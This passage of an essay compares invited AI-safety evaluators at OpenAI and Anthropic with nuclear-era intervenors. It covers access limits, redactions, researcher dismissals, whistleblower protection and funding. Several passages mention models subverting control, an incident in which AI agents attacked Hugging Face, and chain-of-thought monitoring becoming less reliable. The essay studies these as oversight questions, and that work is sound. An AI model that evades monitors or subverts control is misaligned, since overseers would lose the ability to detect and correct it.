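METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts. This is OpenAI's largest such run so far. METR can sample checkpoints from it, read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged, and set its own priorities. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

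Goodfire's job is the least like an outside review. It will use its own software to study models' internals during training. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. His post also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a watchdog probably shouldn't count it as scrutiny.

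None of the agreements at OpenAI gives evaluators the general access that Altman's phrase suggested. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

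OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, since six weeks with one team is a sensible way to find problems, and Transluce says the two intend to follow it with broader and deeper access in early 2027. But Altman didn't describe a pilot when he made the promise in September. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had since dismissed, called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. Mowshowitz reached a similar view, though he welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators.

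### What METR could publish about Anthropic

The Anthropic agreement gives the broadest access of any in the table, so it is a good test of how much information reaches the public. METR published two reports on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Both were about using AI to automate AI research, which could make models improve faster than people can check them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI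 developers".

Anthropic has an understandable reason to object to publishing the redacted details. If it has found a way to speed up its research with AI, the details are evidence of danger, but they would also show competitors how to do the same, which might make the danger worse. Without them, though, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have come to a different view.

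Redactions don't always matter this much. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Two assessments are too few to establish a pattern, but evaluators with deeper access may come across more that a company wants to keep secret.

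The other November report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That finding would be valuable to a watchdog, which could hardly have reached it from the public version of the risk report.

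### Apollo's four months at OpenAI

Apollo's pilot shows in more detail how an embedded evaluation works. Six people are to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert efforts to keep them, or their successors, under control. Mowshowitz reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
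3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will start with the first claim and publish a report on it, then another on the rest. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour its monitors had flagged. OpenAI researchers can explain the context, and Apollo gets computing power to run its own tests.

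This is far more than any customer can see, and the checkpoints may let Apollo trace a problem to the stage of training where it began.

The rules on conversations are more restrictive. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows that a monitor wasn't working during part of a training run. If the engineer approaches Apollo but isn't on the list of approved contacts, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive, according to NPR. That would deter an employee who was nervous about speaking up. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can hear the story but can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

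OpenAI has some reason for a rule like this, because a casual remark may be wrong and an evaluator could misunderstand it. Apollo can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But under the rule, the company hears about the most sensitive conversations before they happen.

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It has already used this right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

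If Meinke is right, Apollo might still offer useful evidence on the first claim, for that part of that model's training. It would have little basis for judging the third claim, about how models behave across OpenAI's internal use. Nightingale's researchers said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. The complaint came less than three weeks after the announcement, so OpenAI has time to widen the access, and Apollo's reports will show whether it does.

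### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

METR had already worked under tight limits when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, and OpenAI could redact the report, which METR published in August.

METR's three people worked for six days, or 18 person-days, while Apollo's pilot comes to roughly 500 person-days if all six people work on it full-time. METR made good use of its time, and its findings went well beyond OpenAI's first account of the attack. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says the team tried to publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views. She tells those who read the report carefully that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

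METR seems to have come fairly close to that standard, which is high for a report of this kind. It published an appendix on its methods, though not its code or prompts. But readers can interpret only the evidence that METR had time to find and permission to publish.

The agreed questions also limited what the investigation could show. METR was studying how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated, not which managers had approved the test or how often OpenAI had had similar incidents. Duvenaud said in September that OpenAI hadn't disclosed all of its loss-of-control incidents. METR's report on one attack couldn't confirm or refute that, and watchdogs couldn't require anyone to investigate it.

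### An opponent with rights and a guest under contract

In some ways, embedded evaluators get much better access than nuclear intervenors. An intervenor usually has to argue from the applicant's calculations, while METR can run its own experiments on checkpoints of OpenAI's largest training run. Evaluators can also start while the company is still training a model, whereas intervenors have to wait for an application.

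Confidentiality restricts both intervenors and invited evaluators, but an intervenor can use confidential documents in front of judges who don't work for the applicant. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the foundation is part of the organisation under review.

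The same committee can hear disputes. If OpenAI refuses Transluce a document, Transluce can complain to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the committee. It can go directly to the committee if that doesn't work, and it can tell the public that OpenAI refused. A determined evaluator could embarrass the company this way, but it couldn't get an order requiring OpenAI to hand over the document.

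An intervenor also chooses its own objection, and the applicant can't remove the intervenor from the case for being hostile. If the judges admit the objection, they have to rule on it. An evaluator's findings may persuade a developer to delay a release, but the developer decides whether to delay it.

Gyges objects that Anthropic could ask METR to leave, whereas bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't opt out of supervision. Gyges also argues that METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

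The argument about team size is weak, since Diablo Canyon's few resident inspectors were heavily outnumbered too. But those inspectors could rely on the threat of NRC penalties. Six evaluators with no power to penalise anyone have to find much more on their own, and the company can end their access. Gyges is right about that, and a bigger team wouldn't solve these problems.

### Does dependence soften the criticism?

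METR seems willing to criticize the companies it evaluates. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

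METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, and METR published its review of the original alongside an updated review so readers could see what it had objected to. It is not clear that a hostile watchdog with the same material would have written a better review.

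Apollo and Transluce have also been frank about the terms OpenAI gave them. If companies had wanted only flattering reviews, they could have found less demanding evaluators.

There are still good reasons to worry about invited evaluators' independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Evaluators also usually want to be invited back. Transluce expects a larger assessment in early 2027 but hasn't finalised the details, so it has something to lose by annoying OpenAI in its first report. Its candour so far suggests that it will ignore this pressure, but outsiders have no way of noticing when an evaluator softens a sentence or drops a line of inquiry.

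Selection is probably a bigger problem than pressure, because a company doesn't need to pressure an evaluator if it can choose one that asks questions it is happy to answer. OpenAI has good partners for studying whether its models are misaligned, an important question that its own researchers want answered, but it hasn't invited The Midas Project to read the emails about its safety frameworks.

Cotra proposes countering favouritism by having evaluators publish their evidence. Other experts could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The proposal is persuasive, and it would also bring in scientists who don't stand to gain from faster AI development. But it depends on the evidence being published unredacted, and most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment of Anthropic was redacted.

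### What uninvited watchdogs gain

Watchdogs do gain from the new access. They can quote METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, which carries more weight than their own suspicions would. NPR reported that METR's findings about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work had prompted calls for new regulation. Groups that rate companies can also use evaluators' accounts of the conditions they worked under. Without Apollo's complaint, the Future of Life Institute might have had to rely on OpenAI's description of the pilot when it next graded the company on outside experts' access.

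The published findings can be hard for watchdogs to check. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, EconoTimes reported. A group that doubts METR's results on a closed model can criticise METR's reasoning but usually can't repeat the experiment.

Evaluators are also limited in what they can publish about internal deployment, the area where watchdogs know least. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but its agreement forbids it to publish any results about such models. The committee of the foundation's board will see those results.

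The biggest limitation for watchdogs is that they don't choose the questions. OpenAI invited its four organisations to study misaligned behaviour, internal evaluations, monitoring and the inner workings of models during training. None of their announced assignments covers The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-6 Astra's missing risk tiers. But Amodei's original proposal included checking whether companies kept their commitments, so a broader agreement could cover this kind of complaint.

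For now, a group that hasn't been invited in can send its questions to an evaluator that has. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and report a refusal, so either might investigate a good question from outside. But neither has to, and OpenAI can refuse to let them.

Inviting evaluators could even make other groups' work harder if companies treated it as a reason to disclose less to the public. Anthropic says it invites evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives them deep access instead. That makes sense for material that would help criminals or competitors, but it would be a bad reason to stop publishing ordinary safety documents. Transluce itself warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency.

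## Where do watchdogs find people with inside technical knowledge?

Watchdogs mostly get inside technical knowledge from former industry employees and current ones who are willing to talk. Nuclear critics recruited a few such engineers in the 1970s and worked with some of them for decades. Many people have left AI companies in recent years, but few of them work for watchdogs, and some can't speak freely about what they saw.

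### The emergency-cooling hearings

The biggest early test of outside nuclear expertise was a dispute about what would happen if a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water. The chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel, which could melt. Each plant therefore had an emergency core cooling system to pump in more water. By the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, relied heavily on these systems because reactors had grown so large that a molten core might break through the containment building.

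In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model's core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and according to the NRC's short history of the period, in many ways the tests didn't accurately simulate a real plant. But the researchers hadn't expected the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations that plants relied on. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971, it announced interim rules for emergency cooling.

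The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded in Massachusetts in 1969, called the interim rules "operationally vague and meaningless". Two of its main critics of the rules were Henry Kendall, a physicist at MIT, and Daniel Ford, an economist, neither of whom designed reactors. They worked largely from the AEC's own research reports, comparing the experimental results with what the AEC said about the cooling systems.

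Intervenors were meanwhile raising emergency cooling in licensing cases for individual plants. In one 1971 case, the judges treated ten of 31 safety objections as challenges to the AEC's rules, including those on emergency cooling, and set them aside for possible referral to the commissioners. The AEC decided to address emergency cooling in a single national hearing, which began in January 1972.

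Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, list the participants in the hearing on these systems as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with UCS providing the coalition's technical expertise. According to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an undated online history, the hearing took 135 days spread over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

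UCS couldn't run its own reactor experiments, but it could question the people who had. Two AEC staff members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors in a 1971 memo that the evidence didn't give a clear basis for licensing. The memo came out during the hearing, and they testified about it. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which did research for the AEC, also testified that he had doubts and that other researchers shared them.

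The AEC's standing committee of safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), was harder to question. In a letter sent just before the hearing, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the committee said the public should get its advice only in written consensus reports. It did later answer questions from the hearing board (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1973). But a consensus report doesn't necessarily show which members had doubts, and those were the members UCS would most have wanted to question.

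### What changed in the final rule

The most important technical evidence came from Oak Ridge. A reactor's fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Very hot steam oxidises the cladding and makes it brittle, so it could shatter when emergency cooling water hits it. The pieces could then block the flow of water through the core.

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces how the AEC arrived at its limits. David Hobson at Oak Ridge heated cladding tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into short rings and crushed the rings. Tubes heated to 2,400°F were far more brittle than tubes heated to 2,200°F, even when the layer of sound-looking metal was about as thick. At the higher temperature, enough oxygen could dissolve in that metal to make it brittle too.

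The interim rules had let cladding reach 2,300°F in a calculated accident. The final rule cut this to 2,200°F and limited oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness. The 17% limit also came from the rings. At about 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water refilling the core, a slowly crushed ring lost all its ability to bend once the brittle layers made up 44% of the wall. The AEC's staff calculated that the 17% limit would keep the cladding below that point if companies used a particular equation to work out the oxidation.

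UCS deserves little of the credit for these numbers. The commissioners noted that the companies largely agreed on the 17% limit, and Oak Ridge had done the key experiments. *ECCS Integrity Questioned* describes the revisions to the interim rules as small but important.

UCS may also have been too pessimistic about the cooling systems. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted a study that found many, if not most, reactor designers considered the final rules excessively conservative. Later, more realistic tests in Idaho confirmed that the calculations required by the rules had large safety margins. But Hache and Chung found that the experts at the hearing hadn't properly understood how hydrogen absorbed by the cladding could make it brittle, even with less than 17% oxidation.

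UCS was right on the narrower point that the AEC had claimed more confidence than its evidence justified. The hearing forced the AEC to explain its reasoning and gave the AEC's own doubters an audience. In 1973 the AEC also put reactor safety research under new management and pushed for much more funding for it. The physicists von Hippel and Primack (1972) argued from case studies that a few scientists can be surprisingly effective in such disputes. That seems true here, but Kendall and Ford would have had a much weaker case without the people at Oak Ridge and the AEC.

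### The engineers who left

Some nuclear insiders later went to work for the critics. Carl Hocevar, who had worked on computer models of reactor accidents in Idaho, resigned in September 1974 and joined the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). His resignation letter made the front page of the New York Times.

Robert Pollard, an NRC safety engineer, followed in early 1976. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that he called the Indian Point plants in New York "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, chairman of the utility that owned the first two reactors there, replied that the site had operated for twelve years without harming the public. That record was weak evidence about rare accidents, because by the arithmetic used earlier for tests of AI models, twelve years without an accident only rule out a rate above roughly one in five a year. But Pollard's resignation didn't prove that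 an accident was likely either, and other government scientists disagreed with him.

UCS hired Pollard, who worked there on reactor safety for about twenty years. He had managed licence reviews at the NRC, so he could tell UCS what the agency's reviewers normally asked for and which problems they had left unresolved. An outside physicist could have learned this only slowly, if at all.

Three managers at General Electric, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together in February 1976. Bridenbaugh had led a review of the containment design of the company's reactors, Hubbard had managed quality assurance for them, and Minor had managed the design of their control systems. They founded a consultancy, MHB Technical Associates, which worked for state and local governments and for intervenors. For example, its engineers testified for Suffolk County in the long fight over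 the Shoreham plant on Long Island.

The consultancy made their knowledge available to groups that couldn't afford to employ a reactor engineer all year. It also gave them a financial interest in the disputes, since clients who opposed a plant paid MHB to find problems with it. Critics could also fairly point out that the three supported a Californian campaign to restrict nuclear power and had resigned during it. Neither fact shows whether a particular calculation was right, and the companies' engineers could challenge MHB's work at the hearings.

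David Lochbaum's career took a similar turn two decades later. He had worked in the nuclear industry for about 13 years when, in 1992, he and a colleague, Donald Prevatte, reported a problem with used-fuel cooling at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. They were dissatisfied with how the utility and the NRC responded. Lochbaum joined UCS in 1996 and spent most of the next 22 years there, reading inspection reports and petitioning the NRC on behalf of people who mostly lacked his training.

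### How scarce the help was

In their 1974 book *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper studied how citizen groups used technical information in nuclear hearings and found that most struggled to get expert help. The Union of Concerned Scientists could draw on scientists at MIT and Harvard, but a group without a research university nearby often depended on whichever volunteers it knew. A volunteer might be a good physicist or biologist and still know little about reactor design.

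Intervenors struggled to find experts in large part because the AEC and the nuclear industry already employed most of the people who knew the subject. According to an NRC history, 25 contractors were carrying out more than 50 safety research projects for the AEC in 1967. An engineer whose laboratory depended on AEC funding might privately sympathise with an intervenor and still refuse to testify.

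Ebbin and Kasper were scathing about the licensing hearings, whose outcomes they thought were largely predetermined. If they were right, better experts wouldn't have helped most groups stop a plant. But experts could still help a group get a design changed or a condition added to a licence, and tell it which objections to drop.

### Where AI evaluators and watchdogs recruit

AI evaluators recruit from much the same pool as developers' safety teams. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded the evaluator METR. Research-mentoring programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, have trained some people who went on to work for developers and others who went on to work for evaluators.

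People also move the other way. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from three dismissed OpenAI researchers, describes their careers. OpenAI hired two of them from organisations that test its models. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, where she had once been an intern. The third, Tomek Korbak, had worked at Anthropic.

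Most watchdogs have far fewer technical staff than evaluators such as METR, which has about 35 employees. The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch have each depended largely on one person. The Future of Life Institute relies on outside graders for expertise. This is enough for reading a safety framework, but part-time graders can't spend months reproducing a test.

A watchdog group can notice without a machine-learning engineer that a system card has left out the promised risk tiers, but it needs one to judge whether OpenAI's substitute tests of autonomy were any good. The watchdogs' best-documented complaints so far have mostly been the kind that don't require an engineer, probably in part because of who works for them.

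Pay makes recruitment harder. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs with salaries from about $300,000 to well over $500,000 a year, plus shares. The UK's AI Security Institute offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000. METR has advertised salaries much closer to the developers' basic pay, but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares that might be worth millions. A one-person watchdog can't match what any of them pay, so it has to find people who care a great deal about the work or already have enough money.

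Former employees who still own shares in a developer can also have a conflict of interest, because they would lose money if a damaging report lowered the shares' value. Watchdogs and evaluators should at least ask about shareholdings before they let someone judge a former employer.

### What former employees can say

Former employees can tell a watchdog what to look for, even if they can't hand over documents. They may know that a company kept a particular record, that staff argued about a test, or who had to approve a release. The watchdog can then ask much more precise questions in public.

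In 2024, staff who left OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing. He was then free to criticise OpenAI, but he couldn't share all of his evidence because a non-disclosure agreement still prevented him from revealing confidential information.

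After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them and wouldn't take away vested equity. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, the signatories said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They wanted companies to set up anonymous channels for raising risks and not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed.

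Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for accusing the company of recklessness without offering many details. This is a weakness of former employees as sources, though confidentiality agreements may partly explain it. If a watchdog repeats an insider's warning without details that others can check, such as a date, a test result or the name of a document, the public has to trust the insider's judgement.

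Former employees have also helped outside groups more directly. Fortune reported that in 2025, several former OpenAI researchers signed both an open letter and a court brief opposing the company's restructuring. They were useful because they could describe what OpenAI had told its staff about its mission, which outsiders could only infer.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job at an AI developer is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Contracts can't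 override this protection. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to people who use it.

SB 53 is of limited use to watchdogs because it protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher knows that the company never assigned risk tiers to GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 would protect the researcher for telling the attorney general, but not for telling The Midas Project. An engineer outside the safety teams may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which also mainly protects reports to government and managers. SB 53's protection for former employees is less clear.

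Nuclear workers have had broader protection since 1978, two years after the General Electric engineers resigned. A federal law forbids nuclear employers, including contractors, to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns with their employer or the NRC, or who testify in nuclear safety proceedings. When an intervenor calls a plant worker as a witness, the worker therefore has some legal protection. AI watchdogs have no equivalent proceeding in which a developer's employee could testify for them.

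### The OpenAI dismissals

The limits on talking to outsiders became a public issue in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's side on 1 October. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what information each had mishandled.

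The researchers' accounts suggest three quite different cases, only one of which was mainly about METR:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter says the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he made every effort to follow them.
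- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said senior people at OpenAI knew about this work and seemed to support it, and that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department hadn't removed it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

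All three denied leaking to The Information for an article about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak might have told METR something that a written policy prohibited, while colleagues had been doing the same for years without trouble. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff share during a sensitive investigation. But OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers said at least some were still being developed. Dated copies of the policies and Korbak's messages to METR would probably show whose account was more accurate. Wang's account would be easier to check, since her requests to the IT department should have left a record.

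In an earlier dispute of this kind, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company had accused him of leaking because he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback. He, too, said that he had removed sensitive material and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses his account.

Whatever the reasons for the 2026 dismissals, they give other employees cause to be cautious. If METR's own contact at OpenAI can lose his job over how he spoke to METR, a colleague without that role will think hard before answering a watchdog's email. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

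The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR in November. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to clarify how employees could work with outside safety organisations. The list of approved contacts in Apollo's agreement makes the rules clearer, but it sacrifices the informal conversations the researchers wanted to protect.

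*ECCS Integrity Questioned* recounts an allegation, published in *Science*, that the AEC's research division forbade its safety researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly. If that was true, even the government's reviewers had trouble reaching the people who knew most about emergency cooling.

### Do close ties help or hurt?

Shared training and friendships probably do both, but in different parts of an evaluator's work. They help most with technical judgement, because someone who has trained large models is more likely to notice that a test was too easy or that a reassuring graph leaves out an important comparison. Korbak and colleagues said that close communication with outside investigators was essential to building trust during the Hugging Face investigation, and METR's report included much that OpenAI's first account had left out. That doesn't prove personal contact made the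 difference, but it is hard to see how three people could have learned so much in six days without help from OpenAI's staff.

Friendship is more of a problem when an evaluator has to decide how harshly to judge people. Evidence can support a range of conclusions, and an evaluator who knows that a former colleague worked late to fix a safeguard may choose a kinder one without noticing. Hoping for a job at the company could have the same effect. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that this pressure isn't overwhelming.

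People with the same training may also overlook the same things. Many evaluators and company safety researchers worry most about models that deceive people or escape control. Those are serious problems, but an experienced investigator of consumer fraud or industrial accidents might ask different questions about the same company.

The emergency-cooling hearings had a better arrangement than complete separation or close friendship between watchdogs and insiders. The Oak Ridge researchers, who depended on the AEC for funding, knew the experiments and answered questions truthfully. Kendall and Ford knew less about reactors, but they were independent of the AEC and could decide what to ask. An AI watchdog might get some of the same benefit by pairing a former lab researcher with someone who has never worked for a developer. It would also help to disclose shares and past employment, and to keep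 people off reviews of their own recent work.

### Which knowledge lasts

A reactor engineer's knowledge can stay useful for a whole career, because plants run for decades and many share a design. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, journalists sought out Bridenbaugh because several of the damaged reactors had the type of containment he had reviewed at General Electric in the 1970s.

Some AI knowledge lasts reasonably well and applies at more than one company. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a researcher who has seen one model learn to cheat because cheating was rewarded will know how to look for this in another. Knowing how to design a fair test is useful anywhere. Insiders also learn how a company behaves before a release, including which teams are short of time, how people argue about a borderline result, and what sort of record they leave. These habits differ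 between companies, but someone who has worked at one can at least ask sensible questions about another.

Details about a particular model or safeguard go out of date much faster. A trick that defeats a filter may stop working after the next update. A watchdog can learn little about a new model from an estimate of what its predecessor could do, and a company can quickly reorganise its monitoring or change its approval rules. Korbak and colleagues complained that conduct OpenAI considered normal one month might be grounds for dismissal the next, so a former employee's account of company policy needs to include the date it describes.

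Even a fairly general skill can lose value quickly. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni helped start a paper that called monitoring models by reading their chains of thought a "new and fragile opportunity". Korbak later investigated why this monitoring became less reliable in Astra-class models. A researcher who left OpenAI before Astra might advise a watchdog to trust the method more than is now justified.

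Former insiders therefore need a way to keep their knowledge current. Lochbaum left UCS in 2009 to teach reactor technology at the NRC's training centre for about a year, then returned. An AI researcher could refresh their knowledge by temporarily joining a developer or an embedded evaluator, but might have to sign a confidentiality agreement that made it harder to work for a watchdog afterwards.

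## Who pays for outside scrutiny?

Employing someone like Lochbaum for two decades takes money. Most American nuclear intervenors didn't have much, and the NRC has never paid for their lawyers or experts. Funding varies much more among the AI groups. METR took in more than $13 million in 2024, while The Midas Project had about $50,000 in the bank or in pending grants late that year.

### Nuclear intervenors mostly paid their own way

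In the 1970s, a typical citizens' group opposing a nuclear plant raised money from its members and neighbours, and looked for lawyers and scientists who would work cheaply or for free. A few opponents had more money, such as Suffolk County, which had tax revenue and spent millions fighting the Shoreham plant. But the utility could usually count its lawyers and engineers as part of the cost of the plant and recover much of that cost from its customers, including any who were intervening against it.

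Groups began asking the NRC for financial help soon after it opened in 1975. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, advised in 1976 that the commission could lawfully pay participants who couldn't afford to take part, if it needed their participation to make a proper decision. The NRC declined that November, largely because it thought its staff already looked after public safety and that Congress should decide whether taxpayers should pay private groups to argue their case. The first reason was a little weak so soon after the emergency-cooling hearings, where critics had helped draw out doubts among the government's own experts.

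The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 reopened the issue. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, proposed an Office of Hearing Counsel inside the NRC. Its lawyers would stay out of the staff's informal talks with applicants, press safety issues at hearings and appeal when they lost. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, recommended both a public counsel and funding for intervenors. A public counsel would have had a salary and steady access to experts, which few residents' groups could match. But the counsel would also have decided which objections to raise, so a group with other objections would still have needed its own money.

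In its appropriations act for the 1981 fiscal year, Congress barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from using its funds to compensate intervenors, the outside parties who take part in its proceedings. The NRC had just started giving intervenors free transcripts and copying, and the Comptroller General concluded that this also violated the ban. In 1986, a federal appeals court held that the ban also overrode a general law that lets people who win cases against the government recover their legal costs. Congress made the ban permanent in 1992.

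The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, partly by billing applicants for the hours its staff spend reviewing their applications. Applicants therefore pay for scrutiny of their own reactors, but none of that money can go to an engineer hired by an intervenor.

### Canada pays before the hearing and California after it

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has run a participant funding programme since 2011 and recovers the cost from the companies it licenses. Individuals, non-profit groups and Indigenous communities can apply before a hearing. They must show a direct interest in the project, relevant local or Indigenous knowledge, or a plan to give the commission useful information it wouldn't otherwise have. A committee independent of the commission's staff recommends who should get funding and how much.

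The commission has often offered roughly C$100,000 for a major hearing, shared among several applicants, so a group might get enough for one expert report. Northwatch and the Canadian Environmental Law Association have both received this funding, even though they have criticised nuclear projects for years.

California's Public Utilities Commission decides what utilities may charge. Since the 1980s, it has been able to order them to compensate groups that represent customers, mainly residential ones, for taking part in its cases. A group has to say early in the case that it intends to claim, and show that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship. After the decision, it must show that it made a "substantial contribution", for example because the commission adopted one of its arguments. It can then collect market rates for its lawyers and experts. Awards in a large case can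 reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, and The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group that takes part in many cases, has collected well over $1 million in some years.

The California commission can't rule on radiation safety, which is a federal matter, but nuclear critics have used its compensation scheme. The Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, a Californian group, has won compensation for work on the costs of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. If it took an objection about the same plant to the NRC, it would have to pay for its own experts.

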